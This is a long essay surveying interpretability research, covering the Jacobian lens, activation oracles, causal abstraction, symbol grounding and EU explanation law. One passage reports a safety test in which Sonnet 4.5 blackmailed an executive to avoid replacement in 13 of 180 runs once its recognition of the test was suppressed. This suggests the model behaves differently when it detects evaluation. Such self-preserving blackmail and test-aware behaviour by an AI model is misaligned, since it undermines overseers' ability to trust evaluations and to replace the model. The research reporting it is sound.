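In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran many tests of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find the internal states that a model can put into words and see what else those states do.

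Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. It calculates how a tiny change to this activation would alter the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one, $t'$. It then averages the result over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

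Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. These are the words the activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, in a typical text.

The averaging matters because a concept can have many effects. In a question about legs, a state that means "spider" makes "eight" more likely. In a story, it might make "web" or "scream" more likely. Across many texts these effects tend to cancel out, leaving the tendency to say "spider".

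This gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. The researchers define the J-space as the set of activations one can build by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It acts as a kind of working memory from roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mostly show the next word of the output.

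Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

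Swapping the animal, which is the middle step, took effect earlier in the network than swapping the number, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model represents the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

To see how much of a concept lies in the J-space, the researchers found directions for concepts without using the lens. They split each direction into the part that the J-space can express and the rest, then used each part for swaps.

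| | J-space part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the directions for named concepts | 6–7% | about 93% |
| Swaps that put the new item among the five likeliest answers | 59% | 5% |
| Share of variance in the directions for hidden middle steps | 10–15% | 85–90% |
| Swaps that changed the final answer as predicted | 61% | 28% |

When the researchers held the J-space part fixed, the figure fell from 28 per cent to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

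The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the full activations in any layer. Variance measures how much activations differ from one input to another, not how much each part contributes to the output, so it doesn't follow that words cover less than a tenth of what the model does. For questions with a hidden step, the answer depended mostly on the J-space.

### What the model does without those words

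To see what depends on the J-space, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues deleted the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. The model also became much worse at translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets. But it could still classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and do multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also did much better at mathematics when it could write out its steps, presumably because it then didn't have to keep them in the J-space.

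A passage of Spanish shows how a model can use the same information both ways. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said the passage was French. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for eight passages.

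The other example is about line breaks, which an earlier study had explained in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the geometry of a curve. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the J-space, but the model still broke its lines in about the right place. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and numbers did appear. The researchers then replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. The answer changed to 65, but the same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

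These results are evidence against accepting only the model's own words as an explanation. Words were enough to predict the answer about the line's length, but finding out how the model places its line breaks would require studying something else, such as the curve in the older model.

People can still name some of what lies outside the J-space. "The number of characters so far" is a good name for what the model tracks when it breaks lines. Many of the sparse-autoencoder features outside the J-space concern grammar and similar bookkeeping, which linguists can often name. So people can sometimes name what the model can't verbalise. Conversely, the lens sometimes lists words that the researchers couldn't make sense of. This is less surprising given that "lack" makes two Google models write short answers.

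A model's description of its own workings can also be wrong. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache recall earlier work from Anthropic in which a model was asked how it had added two numbers and produced an explanation that had little to do with how it had reached the answer. They compare this to the explanations that people sometimes invent for their own behaviour.

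### How far to trust the list of words

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions) appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Swaps also fail often for some kinds of concept. When the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals or numbers across 16 types of question, the answer changed as predicted in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Number swaps failed especially often. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

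Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in the same commentary that his group replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. The J-space is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, but considers the lens only a rough way to read it. He expects false positives and missed concepts, and thinks the lens will be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

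In one safety test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and didn't mention them in its reply. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results. Nanda was impressed because he wouldn't have thought of that explanation himself, and an investigator who had the idea could then test it in other ways.

In the second case, a test gives an AI system the chance to avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when the researchers suppressed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". They conclude that the model had behaved better partly because it recognised the test. Nanda points out that suppressing a direction may simply stop the model from writing the word, and that what it writes early in its reasoning affects what it does later. The experiment doesn't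 settle which explanation is right, but the directions affect behaviour under either one.

### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words doesn't show how the words fit together, so other researchers have trained language models to describe activations in full sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four models on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. Each copy, or oracle, receives a question in English, such as what topic the activations concern, along with the activations themselves in place of some of its usual input. An oracle trained to read a model's activations can also answer questions about altered versions of that model without further training.

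Since an oracle is a fluent language model, it can produce a believable answer whether or not the activation supports it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that when publicly released oracles were tested on safety tasks, about half of their free-text answers were too generic to check. It also reports that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Some researchers therefore ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree often enough. This removes some made-up answers, but not those caused by a consistent bias, because the oracle would give the same wrong answer each time.

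An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence from an oracle's ability to express it, and describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles given further training. If an oracle's output doesn't mention deception, that is weak evidence that the activation contains nothing about deception. A probe for the same concept could provide an independent check.

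Natural language autoencoders check their descriptions during training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. The first describes an activation $h$ in writing, and the second has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, yet the ones the first model writes read like plausible interpretations and became more informative as training went on, according to the researchers' own measurements.

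A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but not that every claim in the description is true. Suppose an activation represents Spanish and legal language, and the description says "a Spanish contract, drafted by an angry lawyer". If the second model has learned to ignore remarks about mood, it can rebuild the activation accurately even though nothing in the activation corresponds to anger. The two models might also come to use an ordinary word in an unusual sense, which would mislead human readers while still allowing accurate reconstruction.

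Two further checks could test for these problems. Researchers could delete one claim at a time from the description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. They could also reword the description without changing its meaning. If the reconstruction then became much less accurate, the exact wording must have carried information that a human reader would miss. Even if a description passed both checks, it would show only what the activation contains, not whether the model uses it.

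For now, it is also hard to find anything to check the descriptions against. In one comparison, an automated auditor did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with natural language autoencoders in some settings. Nanda found the result encouraging but wasn't confident that the answers used to score it were correct, because they also came from natural language autoencoders.

### What a good picture or label is evidence of

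The monitor described earlier watches a feature labelled "nerve agents". If the label is based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly, it is evidence that the feature responds to nerve agents in that collection of text. If the label also predicts weaker responses, in several collections, it is better evidence of what the feature responds to in general. A comparison with a random network would help show that training produced the feature. Only an intervention can show that the model relies on the feature, and only for the kinds of answer tested.

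The J-space gives some support to the view that a model's concepts can be named. Replacing one of its words changes the model's conclusions in ways that the word's ordinary meaning predicts, so the words are more than a convenience for human readers. But a feature that responds to nerve agents may not be the only place where the model represents them, and some of the model's processing may not use any representation that the model can put into words. The person on duty would be right to investigate when the feature becomes active, but shouldn't take its inactivity as proof that the conversation is harmless.

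## Whether structure alone can give a concept meaning

A formula for a concept describes structure, or how a set of states relate to one another. The main objection to purely formal concepts is that very different things can share the same structure. The loop that encodes curves in InceptionV1 is ordered like the hours on a clock face, so its structure alone can't make it about curves. A stronger version holds that a description of structure conveys almost no information, because people can make nearly any set of states fit it.

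### Newman's argument against Russell

The stronger version comes from a dispute about physics. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitches, for example, we can infer that their causes differ and form a series, but not what those causes are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman replied that if we knew only structure, we would know almost nothing.

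Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. For example, we can map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The dots don't resemble people, but the map has the same structure as the group.

Newman gave the example of four people, A, B, C and D. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but the other two pairs have never met, so the four form a cycle. Now suppose we know only that some relation arranges four objects in a cycle. The objects might be a spoon, a cloud, a comma and the Moon. In the logic Russell used, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so we can list spoon and cloud, cloud and comma, comma and Moon, and Moon and spoon. These objects then form a cycle, and we could do the same with any other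 four. We therefore learn only how many objects there are. As *Is Structure Not Enough* explains, this is a problem because knowledge of the external world should come from investigating it, and Russell's view would leave only the number of things to investigate.

Newman also answered an objection Russell could have made, that an arbitrary list of pairs isn't a real relation. He named four objects a, α, β and γ, and considered a relation that connects a to each of the others but connects no other pairs. The list looks arbitrary, but it contains exactly the pairs whose names come from different alphabets, and having names from different alphabets is a real relation, though a trivial one. Russell would then have to insist on an important relation, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations if all we know is which things they connect.

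Newman's solution is to specify the relation. "Some relation arranges these four people in a cycle" is true of any four people, but "acquaintance arranges them in a cycle" could easily be false. For the physical world he suggested causal proximity, which roughly means that two events happen next to each other in space and time. Specifying the relation requires knowing something about it besides its structure, and Russell's theory had ruled out such knowledge. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman that year.

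The same reasoning applies to a network. Suppose a researcher finds four internal states and claims that they represent the seasons because some relation arranges them in a cycle. This claim is empty because some relation arranges any four states in a cycle. It is more informative to say that the network cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order as it reads a diary. Four states can form a cycle in six different orders, and an experiment can show which of these, if any, the network follows.

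Even then, there are 24 ways to pair the states with the seasons, and four of them fit the observed order equally well because state 1 could be any season. To choose between these, the researcher needs to connect the states to something outside the cycle, such as by finding that state 1 occurs when the diary mentions snow.

Newman's argument applies only to descriptions that leave the relation unspecified. The formula for modular addition specifies which activations the network combines and how, so it is a substantial claim that experiments could have refuted. But specifying the relation can still leave open what the states are about, as it does with the seasons.

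### Swapping values between inputs

Causal abstraction is an attempt to specify the relation by experiment. Researchers propose a simple algorithm and a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. They then change a state in the network and the corresponding variable in the algorithm. If the results always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. A participant sees two shapes and two faces and must say whether the relation between the shapes is the same as the relation between the faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match or both pairs differ. One possible algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then checks whether the two comparisons gave the same result.

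An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses this algorithm. The researcher runs the network on one input but replaces one internal value with the corresponding value from a run on another input.

| | Shapes | Faces | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | Triangle, triangle (same) | Smile, frown (different) | No |
| Input 2 | Triangle, square (different) | Smile, smile (same) | No |
| Input 1 with the face comparison from input 2 | Same | Same | Yes |

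The algorithm predicts that the swap will change the answer to yes. The answer to both original inputs is no, so a network that merely copied an answer from one run to the other would fail the test. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the prediction, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

The mapping can be very simple. In a network that Geiger and colleagues wired by hand, one neuron computes the ReLU of the first input minus the second, and another computes the ReLU of the second minus the first. The two neurons have equal values only when the inputs are equal, so together they represent the first comparison.

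Networks that learn from data usually spread information over many neurons. Suppose $p$ is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they differ, $q$ is the same for the faces, and two neurons store $p + q$ and $p - q$. Input 1, where only the shapes match, gives the neurons the values 1 and 1. Input 2, where only the faces match, gives them 1 and −1. Copying the first neuron's value from input 2 into the run on input 1 changes nothing, while copying the second makes both neurons match input 2. To swap only the face comparison, the researcher has to set the neurons to 2 and 0, values that neither neuron had for either input. The researcher must first rotate the space of activations so that its axes line up with $p$ and $q$. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier researchers found no suitable groups of neurons in a network trained on the shapes and faces task, but did find the algorithm after a rotation.

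Causation is the kind of definite relation Newman asked for. But researchers still choose how to divide the network into states, and that choice can bring the problem back. A network might compare the shapes and then work out the final answer in one step from all four objects, without ever comparing the faces separately. Someone could still find a "face comparison" in it by defining the faces as the same whenever the shape comparison and the final answer are both yes or both no. This gives the correct value for every input. Geiger and colleagues show that after such a recoding, the network also matches the original algorithm under interventions, if the interventions can replace whole calculations as well as single values. Yet the network seems to solve the task differently from the original algorithm.

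### A mapping that can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how serious this problem is. If researchers can use any mapping that doesn't lose information, however complicated, then a network that performs a task matches every algorithm for that task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
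- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input exactly.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network already gives the right answers.

These conditions are fairly mild. The second and third show roughly why the result holds. If a layer's state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the value any algorithm would have at that point. If the layer also has a state for every output, the mapping can translate the result of a swap into a state that makes the network give the predicted answer. The mapping then performs the algorithm's computation, so the match is little evidence about the network.

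Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice by training small networks on a version of the shapes and faces task, then using another network to learn the mapping. When they allowed only rotations and reflections, the match became much worse in the third layer. With a more flexible mapping, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible mapping scored over 80 per cent even on untrained networks with random weights.

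The next experiment tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a task about who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the recipient accordingly. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned to do this. But flexible mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to perform the task after about 3,000 training steps, whereas a flexible mapping scored nearly 100 per cent both before training and throughout it.

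The results from untrained models go beyond the proof, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. They also show that the problem arises with mappings that researchers can actually learn. The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer directly. Even the flexible mapping scored only about 50 per cent on it, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping was too small for this algorithm, so the claim about "any algorithm" holds in principle but has not yet been confirmed in every experiment.

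### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a simple mapping can leave too many explanations open. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers wanted to know whether the usual tests would show which steps their network used.

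They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. This search found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

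These numbers may overstate the disagreement about which concepts the network uses, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different steps or place the same steps in different neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent, which could reduce such counts by grouping explanations that differ only in detail. But some of the disagreement is real, since both of the candidate algorithms for XOR passed and they use different intermediate concepts.

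Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had a single minimal mapping, and none had a single circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope that language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks, have fewer explanations too. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits.

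### What could rule out the wrong explanations

Researchers could respond to Sutter and colleagues by allowing only simple mappings, usually rotations or other linear ones. This rules out mappings that do most of the computation themselves. In the Pythia experiment, linear mappings matched the algorithm closely only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's ability did. Linear mappings also make engineering sense, because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use information stored along a direction.

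But a network doesn't have to store everything that way. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that remember a sequence of symbols by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the position, so a linear mapping can't separate the positions. They know of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that needs a non-linear mapping, although some need more than one dimension. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for such models, but it could hide a concept that a network uses. Restricting the mapping also doesn't produce a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues used groups of whole neurons without any rotation and still found 159 mappings.

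Another option is to prefer simple explanations. The compact proofs that researchers used to compare accounts of the permutation networks make this preference precise, because a mapping that needs a huge table of special cases makes a proof longer. Simplicity is a good reason to reject a contrived mapping, but it is less useful when the candidates are about equally simple, as they often were for XOR. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether it would be right to dismiss a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

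Testing explanations on new inputs is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored low. The mapping had depended on the particular names instead of capturing a general mechanism. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about a child who succeeds at the shapes and faces task. If the child compares each pair and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If they fail, the state we labelled "same" at best represents sameness only for faces.

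This reply preserves the most important part of the formal position, because an explanation that correctly predicts behaviour on new inputs gives information about the network that the researcher didn't supply. But predictions can't distinguish between explanations that agree on every input. XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, so there are no new cases to test the rival accounts on.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* draws the bolder conclusion that if a network does well on new data, its states probably correspond to real things. It adapts an argument philosophers use to defend scientific theories, which is that a theory's accurate predictions would be a miracle if nothing in it corresponded to the world. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us which things the network's states correspond to. The classifiers trained on relabelled photographs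 of dogs and cats had states that corresponded to something in ordinary photographs, but not to what the label "cat" would suggest.

The remaining reply starts from what the inputs and outputs mean. If the third and fourth inputs stand for two faces and the output stands for an answer, a state between them can get its meaning from what causes it and what it causes. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property.

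This reply settles which of the four states in the cycle is winter. But it doesn't answer Sutter and colleagues, who fixed what the inputs and outputs mean and still proved that the mapping could assign almost any meaning to the steps in between. Researchers therefore need to combine this reply with a restriction on the mapping or a test on new inputs.

The condition about error also raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks an exact formula is enough. Suppose a network compares faces correctly except that it treats one particular smile and frown as the same. If we describe the network exactly, it computes "same, or this particular smile and frown", and under that description it never makes a mistake. We can say that it misrepresents those two faces only if we prefer the simpler but less accurate description, in which the state means "same". So saying what a concept means can require a judgement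 about what the network is supposed to do, which an exact record of what it does can't provide.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, but they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. On their view, a good explanation depends on what people want to know, which is usually what the network will do in cases they haven't seen. This is a sensible answer to Sutter and colleagues, but it means that whether a formal concept counts as an explanation depends partly on human purposes, which some supporters of the formal position had hoped to avoid.

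### Harnad's dictionary

If meaning starts from the inputs, something has to give the inputs their meaning. Many people think sensory contact with the world must do this. Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) is the standard source for this view. Harnad asks us to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any word refers to.

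Harnad was criticising the AI of his day, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. He proposed connecting some basic symbols to the world through networks that learn to recognise things from sensory input, and then defining other symbols in terms of the basic ones. A system that could recognise horses and stripes could learn the word "zebra" from the description "striped horse" before seeing a zebra.

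The structure of a model's word vectors carries a good deal of information. Suppose that in a model of English the vectors for "dog" and "wolf" are 1 unit apart, "dog" and "banana" are 5 apart, and "wolf" and "banana" are 6 apart. If three words in a model of Chinese have the same three distances, only one pairing of the words preserves them. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) points out that such similarity is enough to build bilingual dictionaries and to match words with images. It argues that Newman's objection therefore applies only to the claim that *some* relation exists, without specifying which. This is correct, because distance is a specific relation. But someone who knew neither English nor Chinese would end up with a list of paired words and still not know that any of them meant "dog".

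In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts, so meaning doesn't have to start with reference. People understand "perpetual-motion machine" although no such machine exists. They know it would run forever without fuel and that physics rules it out. Piantadosi and Hill think a model's internal states can have much of the same meaning if they relate to one another in the same way.

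A rich network of relations leaves less room for reinterpretation than a bare cycle. The days of the week form a cycle, and moving every name along by one day would preserve their order. But offices that close on Saturday and Sunday would then have to close on Sunday and Monday. Each further fact that people write about the days rules out more reinterpretations.

It may never exclude all of them, though. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that its rivers contain a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone on either planet studied chemistry, people on both could have written the same books, but each planet's word "water" would have referred to its own liquid. If so, conceptual role can't settle what a word refers to. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they regard reference as only one part of meaning, not its basis.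 Their view seems right for "perpetual-motion machine", but it is less satisfying for the monitor with a feature labelled "nerve agents", because the person on duty needs to know whether the feature is about actual chemicals.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give an account of how language models can refer to things without having senses. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding": referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They argue that Harnad's problem concerns referential grounding, or whether a state is about something in the world. On their account, this depends on the state's history. The state must carry information about a thing, and it must have acquired the function of doing so because this helped the system succeed.

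A text-only model is connected to water indirectly, through training text written by people who drank it, swam in it and measured it. Predicting the next word doesn't by itself require the model's states to track water correctly, since a false sentence may be just as likely as a true one. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore emphasise reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. If raters prefer true answers about water, training can favour states because they track facts about water. Those states then have the function of tracking such facts, and the account can explain how a state could be wrong, since it can fail to perform that function.

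This account handles Putnam's example better than conceptual role does, because two identical models would refer to different liquids if their training histories led back to different planets. Its weak point is that raters also reward pleasant or confident answers, so training might favour a state because it tracks what people like to hear. Deciding what function training gave a particular state would require evidence about why training kept it, which is hard to get. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that grounding is possible for such models, not that the models understand anything.

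They also argue that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. A camera doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a model that matches pictures with captions could learn only which patterns of pixels go with which words. Newman's argument supports them, since his original target was a theory of perception. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that a general form of Newman's objection challenges every version of the view that perceiving an object depends on its causing our experience. Sensory input can supply a definite causal connection to the world, but we still have to explain how that connection gives a state its meaning.

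### What models learn about the senses from text

Experiments can show how much of the structure of sensory experience a system can learn without senses. Models trained only on text are a stricter test of this than people born blind, who can still touch and hear. But these experiments can't settle which theory of meaning is correct.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou, Artur Kulmizev and colleagues compared text-only models' vectors for colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, so colours that look alike tended to have similar vectors. The match was better for warm colours such as red than for cool ones such as blue. Part of this difference seemed to come from how people use the words, such as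 which other words commonly appear with them.

A model can therefore learn the structure of colour from text, although, as with people born blind, that doesn't show that it knows what seeing red is like. The models tested were from before 2022 and much smaller than current ones, and the correspondence was far from perfect.

The larger models that Xu and colleagues tested in 2025 did less well where the senses were involved, and had the most trouble with properties involving movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual properties. This suggests that sensory data supplies information that is missing from text or hard to extract from it. These results are evidence about how accurate the models' concepts are, but they don't show that the concepts have no meaning. A person who has never played the violin might also misjudge the movements involved and still know what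 a violin is.

Researchers have also tested models on tasks that seem to require pictures. In a classic experiment on mental imagery, people imagine the letter D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, put a J underneath, and say what it looks like. The answer is an umbrella. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales wrote dozens of new problems like this and gave them to language models as text. The best models scored higher than the average of 100 people, and models did best when they could write out more reasoning before answering.

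One can solve the umbrella problem in words. The flat side of a D is on the left, so after the turn it is at the bottom and the curved side forms a dome. A J below the dome looks like a handle. If the models reasoned like this, they are further evidence that a task people usually do with images can be done without images. The experiment is weaker evidence that text alone is enough to learn what umbrellas look like, because by 2025 the leading models had usually learned from images too, even if they received these problems only as text.

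## How far AI systems should have to be intelligible

If a good explanation depends on what people want to know, as Geiger and colleagues hold, one standard of intelligibility is unlikely to suit everyone. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know whether to appeal. The operator of an airport scanner wants to know when it will miss a weapon. An auditor has to check what a bank claims about its system, and a scientist may hope to learn something from a network that nobody knew.

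### A refused loan

A bank might score each loan applicant and lend to anyone who reaches 60. The score is $100 - 0.8d - z$, where $d$ is the applicant's debt as a percentage of annual income and $z$ is a number that a neural network computes from a year of bank transactions. Nobody at the bank can put into words what $z$ measures, but $z$ helps predict who will repay.

| | Debt ($d$) | Network's number ($z$) | Score | Decision |
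|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 12 | 56 | No loan |
| Anna with less debt | 35 | 12 | 60 | Loan |
| Ben | 40 | 0 | 68 | Loan |

The bank can truthfully tell Anna that she would have got the loan if her debt had been 35 per cent of her income. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to a person's data that would have changed the result. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call such explanations crucial for giving people some control when algorithms make decisions about them. Anna can understand and act on this one without knowing anything about the network.

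But an explanation that mentions only Anna's debt leaves out what she would most want to contest. Ben has the same debt and got the loan, so the difference between the decisions is entirely due to $z$. Perhaps $z$ is high because Anna sends money to relatives abroad, but she can't object to that if the bank doesn't tell her. The formula for $z$ wouldn't help, because she couldn't tell from it whether the bank had treated her unfairly. A few typical bank statements with a high $z$ might give her a clue. To challenge the decision properly, she needs a faithful description of $z$ in words, even if it is approximate.

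A formal guarantee could protect Anna without explaining anything to her. For instance, someone might prove that $z$ stays the same whatever country her payments go to. She would benefit from the proof but would have to trust whoever had checked it.

### What European law requires

Anna's clearest right under the EU's AI Act is in Article 86. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, she can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system has this duty, not the company that built it. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to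 their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) holds that explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge those decisions effectively. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. An opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc gives a less hopeful view of the practical effect of Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The right to explanation in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an equivalent right.

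Article 86 does not mention the concepts inside a system, so a bank could probably comply without knowing what any neuron represents. But $z$ was a main element of Anna's decision, and describing it as "a number from our network" is hardly a clear and meaningful explanation. The article therefore gives banks a reason to use factors they can describe, although courts may interpret "main elements" more narrowly.

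Article 13 also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the people who use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14, which Kästner and Crook quote, requires human overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, watch for anomalies and be able to intervene. Neither article requires the system to use human-like concepts. An overseer who had learned the system's weaknesses through training and practice could meet the requirements of Article 14 without having a name for anything inside the system.

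The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) said that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date is for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties and its text gives no date, so it isn't obvious that the postponement covers it.

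### Whether people meet the same standard

A human loan officer might not have given Anna a better explanation. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics ask more of AI than of people because they overestimate how transparent people are. They quote a researcher who said that human credit checkers favour well-dressed applicants over unshaven, dishevelled ones. An officer influenced by appearance might sincerely give a different reason afterwards. In 2022, Emma Young reported for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think people want algorithms explained partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

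Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, but they think the explanation should offer the practical reasons people give each other, such as "your debts are high for your income". They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player who says that the computer "wants" to protect its queen is taking this stance. In their view, explanations that are longer or more technical than the purpose requires can make a decision less transparent.

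Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the double standard argument from two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is true, it is a mistake to want those systems to be more transparent.

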